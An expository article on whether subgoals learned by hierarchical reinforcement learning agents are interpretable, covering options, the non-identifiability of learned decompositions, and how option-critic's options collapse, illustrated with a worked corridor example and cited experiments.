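# Interpretability of Subgoals Learned by Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning

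## Managers, workers, options and subgoals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into levels. An upper level decides what to attempt next, and a lower level chooses the individual actions to achieve it. People plan in a similar way. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) opens with the example of a traveller who considers whether to go to a distant city, then chooses between flying and driving, and eventually has to move the muscles that lift a telephone receiver to call a taxi.

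Subgoals are the intermediate conditions that the upper level passes down. A programmer can write them by hand, but much of the research concerns agents that learn them, and a person looking at learned subgoals may not be able to tell what the agent is doing. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) list interpretability among the benefits of hierarchy, but add that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour that people can interpret.

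### States, actions and return

At each time step, the agent observes a state, which describes its current situation, and takes an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

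The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones weighted down:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later is worth a tenth less. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy, and most learning methods estimate such values from experience.

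For example, suppose a corridor has nine cells, numbered 0 to 8. The agent starts in cell 0, a key lies in cell 3, a locked door stands between cells 5 and 6, and the goal is cell 8. The agent's three actions are left, right and use. In cell 3, use picks up the key; in cell 5, it opens the door if the agent holds the key; elsewhere, it has no effect. The state consists of the agent's cell, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. The shortest solution takes ten steps, with four to get the key (three moves and a use), three to open the door (two moves and a use) and three to walk to the goal. The reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at every other step, so with a discount of 0.9 this solution has a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, from the start.

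Even this task is hard for an untrained agent. If it picks among the three actions at random, it has a 1 in 59,049 chance of making the ten correct choices in a row. Longer attempts improve the odds, but every step gives zero reward until the agent first reaches the goal, so it has nothing to learn from before then. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Rafati and Noelle, 2018) describes the same problem in a similar but larger task, a grid of four rooms where the agent receives a reward of 10 for finding a key and 100 for then reaching a car. Most of the agent's experience there carries no information about reward, and even when it happens to reach a rewarding state, standard methods often fail to learn that state's value.

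### The manager and the worker

Splitting an agent into managers and sub-managers goes back at least to *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992), in which high-level managers learn to set tasks for sub-managers, which learn to carry them out. One of its principles is reward hiding, which means that a manager rewards a sub-manager for completing the task it set, whether or not this serves the level above the manager.

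Most later systems have two levels, a manager and a worker. The manager takes in the state and picks a subgoal from its goal space, the set of possible subgoals, which may be coordinates, learned vectors or sentences depending on the system. The worker takes in the state and the subgoal and acts until it reaches the subgoal or the attempt ends, and then the manager picks again. The manager learns from the task's own reward, while the worker learns from an intrinsic reward, which the designer gives it for pursuing its subgoal. In the corridor, a designer might give the worker a reward of 1 for picking up the key when the subgoal is the key, although the task itself gives no reward for that.

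Some designs combine the two rewards. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), the worker maximises a weighted sum of the task reward and the intrinsic reward. This relaxes reward hiding. It also means the worker can sometimes do well while ignoring the manager's subgoals, so those subgoals may not explain its behaviour.

### Options

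The standard formal account of a sub-policy is the option, which Sutton and colleagues defined in 1999 and which recent work such as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still uses in the same form. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, is the set of states in which the agent may start the option.
- π, the intra-option policy, gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs.
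- β, the termination function, gives for each state the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. Its initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and its termination function ends the option once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a manager can choose among short and long courses of action in the same way. Whether a basic option stops depends only on the current state, so it cannot time out after, say, five steps. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, which can depend on everything that has happened since they began.

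While an option runs, the state alone is not enough to predict the agent's action. An option for picking up an object and another for putting it down may call for opposite movements in the same intermediate position. Explaining what the agent is doing therefore requires knowing which option is running, so it matters a great deal whether people can understand the options.

An option specifies how to act and when to stop, but not the outcome the worker should bring about, which is all a subgoal specifies. Sutton and colleagues joined the two by giving each state in which an option may end a number that reflects how desirable it is to end there. To learn an option that leaves a room by one hallway, they gave that hallway a value of 1 and every state outside the room, including the other hallway, a value of 0. An agent moving at random then learned all eight hallway options of a four-room grid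 by ordinary Q-learning, which improves its value estimates after each step. Sutton and colleagues took the subgoals as given and left open where subgoals should come from.

In the corridor, a person would naturally write three options. *Get-key* can start wherever the agent lacks the key and stops when the agent has it. *Open-door* can start once the agent has the key and stops when the door is open. *Reach-goal* can start once the door is open and stops in cell 8.

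| Steps | Option in force | Worker's actions | Value when the option starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | get-key | right, right, right, use | 0.39 |
| 5–7 | open-door | right, right, use | 0.59 |
| 8–10 | reach-goal | right, right, right | 0.81 |

The manager has made three decisions instead of ten, lasting four, three and three steps. It therefore faces a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), in which a decision may last for a variable and even random time, whereas every decision in an ordinary MDP takes one step. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that, for any MDP and any set of options on it, an agent that chooses only among those options and runs each one to its end faces an SMDP.

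The proof is short. An SMDP needs a set of states, a set of actions, an expected discounted reward for each pair of the two, and a well-defined joint distribution of the next state and the time it takes to get there. The states carry over from the MDP, and the options serve as the actions. As for the reward and the distribution, an option's choices depend only on what has happened since it started, so the starting state and the option together settle both. Learning methods for SMDPs therefore apply directly. Q-learning, for instance, waits until an option *o* that began in state *s* has stopped in state *s′* after *k* steps, and then updates its estimate by

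$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

where *r* is the discounted reward collected on the way and α sets the size of the correction. The only real change from the one-step rule is the exponent *k*. For *get-key*, *r* is 0 and *k* is 4, and 0.9⁴ times the 0.59 that the next state is worth gives 0.39, as in the table.

The theorem applies to a fixed set of options. If the worker is still learning, *get-key* may at first end in the wrong place and later in the right one, so the manager's earlier estimates of its value become outdated. This causes much of the difficulty of learning both levels together.

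### Why learn a hierarchy at all

Adding options to an MDP does not change the best possible return, as Sutton and colleagues point out, because single actions can always match it. Researchers hoped options would provide a quicker and clearer way to reach that return.

Researchers also hoped that options would help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. Suppose an agent in the corridor starts with all estimates at zero and repeats the ten-step solution with one-step Q-learning. Each run moves the value of the goal back by one step, so the estimate for the first move changes only on the tenth run, compared with the third run when the agent uses the three options. Sutton and colleagues saw the same effect in the four-room grid, where they computed values by repeated sweeps over all states. Accurate values spread outwards from the goal by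 one cell per sweep with single actions, whereas every state had an accurate value after two sweeps with the hallway options. They called this a particularly favourable case, since the goal was itself a hallway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the task, though hallway options and single actions together still did better than single actions alone.

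Options also help with exploration. Suppose the corridor's manager chooses at random among the three single actions and whichever of the three options can start. It has four choices each time, so it picks the right option three times in a row once in 64 attempts, compared with once in 59,049 for reaching the goal by random single actions alone. This gain comes from committing to an option until it ends, but that commitment can also lower the return. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) measured the loss in a grid world with a reward of −1 per step. Running each subtask to its end gave a return of −12. Letting the same trained agent reconsider at every step gave −11, and training the manager for step-by-step reconsideration gave −8. An agent therefore has good reason to stick with its subtasks while it explores, but to drop them early once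 it knows the environment.

Skills can also be reused, so an agent that can open doors need not learn to do so again in the next building. How reusable a skill is depends a lot on how its subgoal is defined. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) points out that if a robot's subgoal for grabbing a cup includes the position of every object on a cluttered table, the skill is of little use on any other table.

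Finally, a hierarchy offered a plan that people could read. Klissarov and colleagues contrast the forces at a robot's joints with a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which a person can follow and correct. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies hierarchical policies as inherently understandable. This is somewhat generous, because in many of the systems it describes, the low-level policies come with descriptions in human language. Those descriptions make the plan readable, and a hierarchy learned without them does not start with this advantage.

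Only experiments could show which of these four expectations would hold. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the task without one.

### Three things that "interpretable" can mean

People who call a learned hierarchy interpretable may mean any of three properties. Temporal extension means that an option or subgoal stays in force for several steps, which anyone can check from a record of the manager's choices. Correspondence is the degree to which the learned subgoals match the steps a person would name in the task, so checking it requires a person's list of steps, such as key, door, goal. Faithfulness is the degree to which the worker carries out the subgoal it is given. To check it, an experimenter has to set subgoals by hand, including ones the manager would not have chosen, and watch what the worker does.

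Research on explaining language-processing systems had already made a similar distinction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case when there are legal consequences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the distinction, treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and requires a check that could refute the explanation. A worker's faithfulness to its subgoal is narrower, since it concerns behaviour and not reasoning, but it needs the same kind of check.

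*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* also gives an early reason to expect that subgoals can be faithful without correspondence. According to the paper, a sub-manager need not understand its commands at first, and the meaning a command acquires through learning lies in how it influences the sub-manager's choices. A command can acquire a definite meaning of this kind without matching anything a person would say.

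The corridor example can show each property in isolation. For temporal extension, suppose the manager chooses cell 0 as the subgoal at both step 1 and step 6. The worker, which also earns the task's reward, has learned to ignore the subgoal and makes the usual ten moves. Each subgoal lasts five steps, but the boundary between them falls one step after the key, where nobody would divide the task, and the agent ends up at the opposite end of the corridor from cell 0.

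A manager's record can match the list of subgoals a person would write even if its requests don't affect the worker. Suppose the manager issues an empty request at most steps, "key" at step 4, "door" at step 7 and "goal" at step 10. Each request lasts a single step, and the worker would have made the same moves without it. If an experimenter replaces "door" with "cell 0" at step 7, the agent still opens the door. A reader could not discover this from the record of the original run.

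A hierarchy is faithful if the manager dictates every action (right, right, right, use, and so on), because the worker does exactly what each request specifies. If an experimenter changes a request to left, the worker steps left. But each request lasts only one step, and no person would describe the task as ten button presses. Hierarchies of roughly this shape do occur in practice. Vezhnevets and colleagues report that when the whole system learns from the task's reward, options tend to degenerate into two trivial solutions, one of which is a manager that switches at every step.

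## Why reward alone does not fix a decomposition

In all three faulty corridor hierarchies, the agent still makes the usual ten moves for a return of 0.39, so training on return alone does not favor the readable hierarchy. More generally, for any hierarchy that performs well, others perform equally well but give the subgoals different names, switch between them at different moments, or have an upper level that does nothing useful.

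### Names

Suppose a manager sends goal g in state s with probability μ(g|s), and the worker then takes action a with probability π(a|s,g). Take any one-to-one map f from the goal space onto itself. A new manager sends f(g) wherever the old one would have sent g, and a new worker undoes f before it acts. The probability of each action stays the same:

$$\sum_{g} \mu(f^{-1}(g)\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,f^{-1}(g)) = \sum_{g}\mu(g\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,g)$$

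Both sides add up the same terms in a different order. If the new worker also undoes f before deciding whether to stop, each sequence of states and actions has the same probability under both agents, so their expected returns are equal. A set of n options has n! such labellings, or 6 for three options and 40,320 for eight. In the corridor, the manager could choose *reach-goal* at the start and the worker could respond by fetching the key.

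This argument assumes that both levels learn only from the task's reward. If the designer rewards the worker for picking up the key whenever the manager sends "key", a worker that does something else loses that reward, which ties the name "key" to picking up the key.

Separately trained agents settle on different codes. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about colour or rank. Swapping the colours leaves the rules unchanged, so a pair of agents could use a red hint for whatever they mean by a blue one. The researchers trained twelve agents by the same standard method, varying the random seeds and network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with the other agents.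 When the researchers shuffled the colours separately for each player during training, the score between separately trained agents rose to 15.32, while the score between training partners barely changed. Arbitrary colour codes therefore accounted for much of the poor scores between separately trained agents, though some private conventions survived. One of the retrained agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". A manager from one training run is likely to have similar difficulty with a worker from another.

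### Boundaries

The ten-step path through the corridor has nine gaps between steps, and an option may or may not end at each of them. That gives 2⁹ = 512 ways to cut the path. A person would probably choose the one with segments of four, three and three steps. No state occurs twice on the path, so a single policy can supply all ten moves and a termination function can stop it at any subset of the gaps. The return is 0.39 in every case. If the manager can also choose among three interchangeable options each time one starts, it can produce 3 × 4⁹ = 786,432 different records of the same ten moves.

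Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, found this ambiguity in a related setting, where a program learns skills by fitting recorded behaviour instead of maximising reward. They recorded 2,000 demonstrations of an agent collecting three objects in a 10 × 10 grid, and counted a learned boundary between skills as true if it matched a moment when the agent picked up an object. One method they tested, from *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017), treats the manager's choices as hidden variables to infer from the demonstrations. It found every true boundary, but only 19% of the boundaries it proposed were true, because it had learned skills that lasted one step. Requiring skills to last at least three steps raised that figure to only 26%, and the method then missed almost half of the true boundaries.

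All the methods reproduced the demonstrations well, including one that penalised the length of the code needed to describe the skills. With that penalty, 90% of the proposed boundaries were correct. In a simpler test on sequences of coloured frames, the penalty barely changed the fit to the data (2,838 with it and 2,868 without, where lower is better) but raised boundary accuracy from 87% to 99%.

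### Hierarchies that do nothing

In a fully observed MDP, a flat policy, which picks single actions without a manager, can match any set of options. Hierarchy therefore has no theoretical advantage there in what an agent can represent, as *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) also argues. A designer can put the best flat policy inside a single option that never stops, or let the manager choose every action itself, without losing any return. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes both forms as equivalent to standard reinforcement learning.

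Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested how much the length of options contributes to performance. They used option-critic, a method that learns options and their stopping rules from the return, on a four-room grid with 104 cells and a reward of −1 per step. Going from one option to eight cut the expected journey to the goal from 962.5 steps to 117.4. When they forced every option to stop after one step, the journey still fell from 963.2 steps to 122.5, so the improvement did not come from temporal extension. When the worker took a random action 10% of the time during training, a single option reached the goal in 36.5 steps, which shows that the hierarchy had been making up for poor exploration in this grid.

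*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) goes further and states that options trained to maximise return tend to disappear in the long run for this reason. Equal returns alone do not imply this. If two hierarchies earn the same return, maximising return favours neither, so any steady drift towards trivial options must come from the learning rule or from errors in the value estimates.

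### What an observer can recover

An observer who can see which option is running can still identify the options after they are relabelled. If option 2 starts in many different states and always ends with the agent holding the key, the observer can call it *get-key*. This works only if the option does the same recognisable thing each time. Making the agent run option 2, as in a test of faithfulness, would check whether the name is right.

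Misplaced boundaries are harder to repair, because renaming an option does not change where it ends. If option 2 ends one step after the agent picks up the key, an observer could divide the recorded path at the key instead, but this would describe the agent's behaviour, not how its manager divides the task. If a single option runs from start to finish, it has no parts for an observer to recover. Watching the agent will reveal that this hierarchy is trivial but will not supply a better one.

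The hierarchy is even harder to identify if the observer cannot see the manager's choices. Suppose an agent goes left half the time and right half the time in some state. Its manager may be choosing equally between a "left" option and a "right" option, or between one option that goes left 80% of the time and another that goes right 80% of the time, or it may have a single option that goes each way half the time. These hierarchies differ in more than the names of their options.

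*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves a similar result for an observer who sees how a demonstrator's observations change but not the demonstrator's actions. With one demonstrator, several explanations fit the data equally well, and they differ by more than the names of the actions. If several demonstrators with different habits act in the same environment, then under some further conditions only the names are left undetermined, and a small amount of labelled data determines those.

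Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, prove that their algorithm can, with high probability, closely estimate an expert's true option parameters from states and actions alone. The guarantee holds only if the expert follows a set of options and some regularity conditions are met. If a flat agent walks through the corridor, there are no true options to recover.

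### One task or several

Since the return leaves these choices open, a designer can add a second criterion, such as a penalty for making decisions. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) penalize the agent by η each time it switches options. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η, which is the full η for a one-step option and less for longer options. Harb and colleagues also argue that longer options are easier to interpret because they compress the agent's behavior into fewer messages.

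With only one task, however, that compression goes too far. Wan and Sutton (2022) point out in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* that the best strategy is then to learn one option that solves the whole task and always choose it. The manager makes a single decision, and the subgoal it gives the worker is the whole task.

Their remedy is to score a set of options over several tasks:

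$$J = \sum_{n}\sum_{s} d_0(s)\left[\,v_n(s) - c\,k_n(s)\right]$$

Here d₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s, vₙ(s) is the expected return on task n from s, and kₙ(s) is the expected number of options the manager considers, summed over its decisions in the episode. The constant c is the penalty for each option considered. If every option is available in every state, kₙ is proportional to the number of decisions.

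In the corridor, adding a second task changes the best option. Suppose the agent has to reach cell 8 as often as it has to bring the key back to cell 0, which takes seven steps. The manager has the three single actions and one learned option. The table shows how many decisions it makes.

| Learned option | Reach cell 8 | Bring key to cell 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Runs all the way to cell 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
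| Runs to cell 8 but pauses once it has the key | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If c is zero, all three rows score the same. With any positive c, the whole-task option is best when reaching cell 8 is the only task, and the option that pauses is best when there are two tasks. It pauses at the key because the solutions to the two tasks diverge there. A person would also treat the door as a step, but there is no boundary at the door because neither task turns back there. Adding a third task, to open the door and return to cell 0, would create a boundary at the door.

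Wan and Sutton give a similar example with two rooms, four goals in the right-hand room and one learned option. The best option takes the agent from anywhere in the left-hand room through the hallway and stops in the first cell beyond it. If the option stopped in the hallway, the agent would need one more decision, to move right, in all four tasks. If the option continued past that first cell, its next move would be wrong for at least one task. A person would probably have named the hallway as the subgoal, one cell earlier.

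The researchers also trained two options on 20 goals in a four-room grid. One option travelled clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and both tended to stop at the entrances to rooms, much like two options the researchers had designed by hand. In some rooms, though, the learned options went round the edges and corners before moving on, because most of the training goals were in the corners. This gave them a slightly higher score than the hand-designed pair. The boundaries between options therefore depended on the set of goals, and the researchers had chosen the goals, the number of options and a grid small enough to store in a table. The score also doesn't determine which option gets which label, since swapping the two would not change it.

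### Limits that break the ties

The returns are equal on the assumption that the agent sees the whole state and can store and compute whatever it needs. Suppose the corridor's worker sees only the number of its cell, while the manager sees everything and decides when to switch. In cell 3 the worker must first press use and then move right, so it needs a different instruction for each action. The same happens at the door in cell 5. Boundaries after steps 4 and 7 are now necessary, which leaves 128 of the 512 cuts, and a small penalty per decision would leave only the person's cut of four, three and three steps. One option can no longer handle the whole task, but two can, because the first and last segments share no cells and one option can serve for both. That option would fetch the key at one end of the corridor and walk to the goal at the other, so a single name would not describe it well.

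Limits on memory and computation have a similar effect. When there are fewer options than tasks, some option has to serve more than one task. Klissarov and colleagues compare this to programming, where someone with plenty of time and a single task might do best in assembly language, which controls the hardware directly, but most large projects would be impossible without reusable libraries.

Managers that are trained separately but share a worker also need to agree on what its goals mean, so they can't use private codes. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two strangers who each pick one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pick the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9. Strangers who aim for the higher reward match one time in nine, so they do better with the 0.9 lever, the only one they can single out without a shared name. Hu and colleagues argue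 that their shuffled training is the best rule such strangers could adopt, although *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls the proof informal.

Names that already have meaning before training can also break the tie. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gave each language model its own shuffled numbering of the levers, so that the models could not use the numbers to coordinate.

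Any method meant to produce readable subgoals therefore has to add something to the task's reward, such as more tasks, a penalty on decisions, a restriction on what the worker sees or a vocabulary people already share. Evaluating each method requires identifying what it adds and whether that determines the names, the boundaries or only the length of the options.

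## How options learned from reward collapse

In option-critic, the method that Liu and Jing tested in the four-room grid, the learning rule and errors in the value estimates can together make options collapse. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) proposed the method in *The Option-Critic Architecture* as an alternative to first searching for useful subgoals and then learning a policy for reaching each one, which in the worst case takes as much work as solving the whole task. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent learns the manager, the options' policies and their termination functions together from the task's reward, without subgoals or intrinsic reward.

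### How option-critic learns

The name comes from actor-critic methods, in which an actor chooses what to do and a critic estimates how good those choices are. Here the manager, the options' policies and the termination functions make up the actor. The critic estimates Q(s,o), the expected return from state s with option o running, and V(s), the expected return when the manager is about to choose an option in s. It also estimates Q_U(s,o,a), the expected return if option o takes action a next. When the agent arrives in a new state s′ with option o running, its prospects are worth

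$$U(o,s') = (1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

because the option stops with probability β and otherwise carries on. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The running option picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state s′.
2. The critic moves Q_U(s,o,a) towards the reward plus γU(o,s′).
3. The option's policy makes actions with a high Q_U more likely.
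4. The option's termination probability in s′ goes up or down.
5. The option stops with that probability. If it does, the manager picks the next option, usually the one with the highest value and occasionally a random one.

Step 3 follows the intra-option gradient, which changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_o(a\mid s)}{\partial \theta}\,Q_U(s,o,a)$$

Q_U includes all the reward the agent expects until the end of the episode, even reward it collects after the option has stopped. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with subgoal methods, in which an option improves only its own local reward. Options in option-critic are harder to interpret because they have no outcome of their own that would explain what they are for.

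Step 4 follows the termination gradient. In the formula for U, raising β by a small amount changes U by that amount times V − Q. If the advantage A(s′,o) = Q(s′,o) − V(s′) measures how much better it is to continue than to let the manager choose again, the termination function's parameters ϑ should change in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s',o)$$

The full theorem sums this effect over all later states, weighting each by how often the agent arrives there with that option running. The option becomes more likely to stop when its advantage is negative, meaning it is worse than the manager's alternative, and more likely to continue when its advantage is positive.

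### Why termination only rises

The advantage is never positive if the manager is greedy, meaning that it always picks the option with the highest value. V is then the maximum of the Q values, so the running option's advantage is zero if it is the best option and negative otherwise. As Liu and Jing point out, the update can therefore raise a termination probability but never lower it.

Suppose option 1 has a Q value of 1.00 in some state, option 2 has a value of 0.98, and option 2 is running. V is 1.00, so A is −0.02 and option 2 learns to stop. The size of the gap affects only how fast it learns this. In the original four-room experiments, the termination probability starts at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.25, so about 2,700 visits with this gap would raise it to 0.9, and no later update would lower it.

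Option 1 has an advantage of zero, so its termination probability would stay the same if the estimates were exact. But the estimates fluctuate during training. Suppose the two options are equally good, but on each visit one of them, chosen at random, appears to be 0.02 worse. The running option appears worse half the time, so its average estimated advantage is −0.01 although its true advantage is zero. Errors can make the estimated advantage negative but never positive, so both options become more likely to terminate. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar explanation for why option-critic's options tend to shrink to single actions late in training. Another option often looks better during learning, sometimes only because of noise.

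Exploration weakens the argument slightly. If the manager picks at random 10% of the time, the average value of its choice is 0.95 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.999. If V is this average instead of the maximum, the advantage is +0.001 for option 1 and −0.019 for option 2, so the push to stop option 2 is still 19 times as strong as the push to continue option 1.

Liu and Jing also studied the rule that this gradient approaches, under which an option stops unless it is worth strictly more than V. They prove that if the manager and the stopping test use the same values, the option stops at every step. If the manager explores but the test doesn't account for exploration, the test can keep the current option running when the manager would have tried another. They construct a small case in which this loses at least (T − 2)/64 in reward over T steps, while stopping at every step loses at most roughly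 64 ln T. Over a million steps, the first loss is more than 15,000 and the second is less than 900. This is a worst case, and they give another example in which keeping an option running helps.

Their experiments also gave mixed results across five versions of the four-room grid. With two options, agents that learned when to stop an option needed 12% to 24% fewer steps than agents that stopped at every step. With four options, the two were within 5% of each other, and with eight, the agents that learned when to stop needed 11% to 37% more steps. An agent that learns only from the return therefore has no dependable incentive to keep its options long.

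### What the original experiments found

Bacon and colleagues first tested option-critic in the four-rooms environment, with the goal in the east doorway and moves that failed a third of the time. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal to a random place in the lower right room. Over 350 runs, agents with four or eight options learned the original task about as fast as two agents that chose single actions, and they recovered faster after the goal moved. With four options, termination was most likely near the doorways, which nobody had marked for the agent. This is the paper's best evidence that learned options correspond to subgoals a person might well choose, but it comes from a map of termination probabilities, which shows where options tended to stop and not whether each one led to a particular doorway.

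In Pinball, the agent steers a ball through a maze of obstacles. It learned a nearly optimal set of options within 40 episodes. With four options, the agent used all of them in successful runs, and one option consistently took over near the target.

Bacon and colleagues had to modify training for the Atari games. They report that the termination gradient "tends to shrink options over time", which they say is expected because single actions are enough to solve any MDP. They therefore added 0.01 to the advantage in the termination update, so that an option could continue even if it was slightly worse than the best one. They also added a bonus for randomness, because the options' policies quickly became deterministic. With eight options, the agent scored higher than DQN, a standard agent that chooses single actions, in three of the four games. They later say that a bias towards longer options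 is not necessary for good results, but this can apply only to the smaller tasks, since all four Atari agents used the added 0.01.

They found the options easiest to interpret in Seaquest, a submarine game, when the agent had only two. One option specialised in sequences that included the up button, and the other in sequences that included the down button. These options are easy to label as submarine movements, but a player would more likely describe the game in terms of rescuing divers and surfacing for air.

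### Three forms of collapse

Options can collapse so that each lasts only one step, one option handles the whole task, or the options become copies of one another. The drift in termination explains the one-step options. Harb and colleagues observed this drift in Atari games, where the average termination probability quickly rose to 100% without any correction.

One option can take over because option-critic updates only the option that is running. After a few updates, that option is usually better than options that still have their random starting policies, so the manager chooses it again and it improves further. Klissarov and Precup (2021), in *Flexible Option Learning*, call this the "rich-get-richer" phenomenon. If a manager has two options and explores 10% of the time, it chooses the neglected one only 5% of the time. In the four rooms, Klissarov and Precup found that option-critic relied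 on one option much more than the others, and that an option's actions did not seem to lead anywhere meaningful in places where the manager rarely chose it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* shows the extreme case, a robot's path on which a single option covers every state. It attributes both this and one-step options to badly chosen settings, but these are only part of the explanation, because the upward drift in termination occurs at any learning rate. A similar pattern, which researchers call serial collapse, occurs when language models that could delegate work do everything themselves.

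Options become duplicates because they share a reward. Wherever a state has one best action, every sufficiently trained option will choose it. In the corridor, three fully trained options would all fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal, so the manager's choice among them would make no difference. Some designers add a reward bonus for options that are distinguishable from one another, which changes what the options learn to do.

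Options that do differ have not necessarily specialised. Liu and Jing checked, in every cell of the four-room grid, whether each option had settled on an action that no optimal policy would take. In one version of the grid, a typical option had done so in 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of cells in which every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

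The cause was a setting in the original code that multiplied each advantage by 250 before it reached the option's policy. In a cell the agent had never learned about, an advantage of 0.032 raised the probability of one of the four actions from 25% to over 99.9%. The agent then almost never tried the other three, so it kept choosing whichever action had first looked good there. When Liu and Jing made the worker explore during the second half of training, the average journey for a single option fell from 306.7 steps to 55.4. In the related test where the worker explored throughout, journeys took 36.5 steps with one option and 85.0 with eight.

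A map that colours each cell by the active option can appear to show a division of labour when the manager is only avoiding particular options in cells where they fail. With eight options, the manager still chose a faulty one in 43% of cells although a working one was available.

### Charging for each switch

Harb and colleagues' penalty η for each switch, the deliberation cost, generalises the small correction from the Atari experiments. Stopping is now worth V − η instead of V. Repeating the earlier step with this value gives a termination update in proportion to

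$$-\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,\big(A(s',o)+\eta\big)$$

In the example with values of 1.00 and 0.98, a cost of 0.05 turns −0.02 into +0.03, so option 2 now learns to continue. It learns to stop only in states where its value is more than 0.05 below that of the best option, so small errors in the estimates no longer push it towards stopping.

Their clearest illustration is Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers as much of a grid of paths as possible while avoiding enemies. Without the switching cost, the options learned to end at every step, whereas with it they lasted for long stretches and ended only at certain intersections, where the agent could change direction. Harb and colleagues also tried several costs in four games. The table shows final scores for the version of the method that counts only the immediate cost of a switch.

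| Cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate cost helped in every game, and a slightly larger one reduced the gain. A second version, which also counts the cost of future switches, was more erratic, scoring 700 in Asterix with a cost of 0.010 and 8,700 with a cost of 0.025. An agent without options had higher published scores in Breakout (551.6) and Hero (28,765.8) but a lower one in Amidar (283.9), although Harb and colleagues warn that those tests used different starting positions.

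The right deliberation cost η depends on the size of the gaps between option values, which varies between games and between states. If η is too small, options last only one step. If it is larger than every gap, no option learns to stop, and the manager's first choice lasts for the whole episode. When Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the deliberation cost in the four rooms, the options' termination probabilities tended to be close to 0 everywhere or close to 1 everywhere.

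The deliberation cost can thus restore temporal extension if the designer tunes it. The evidence for correspondence is much weaker, because it consists only of stops at intersections in one game, whose layout made them easy to see. Liu and Jing call the cost a stopgap because it keeps the termination probability away from 1 without removing the pressure towards it. However, their proofs cover only stopping rules learned from the return, and they leave open whether a rule with a switching cost can be shown to help.

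*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the constant η with a cost that the agent learns for each combination of state and option. An earlier variant made the cost depend only on how long the option had been running. Because the cost is learned, the designer does not have to find one number that suits every state. However, learning the cost adds no information about the steps a person would name, so there is no particular reason for the options to stop at those steps.

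### Keeping long options stable

Longer options also caused a problem in deep networks. Bacon and colleagues derived their gradients assuming that the manager, the options' policies and the termination functions have separate parameters, but in a deep network these share every layer except the last. In *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2020) derived a single gradient for the whole network.

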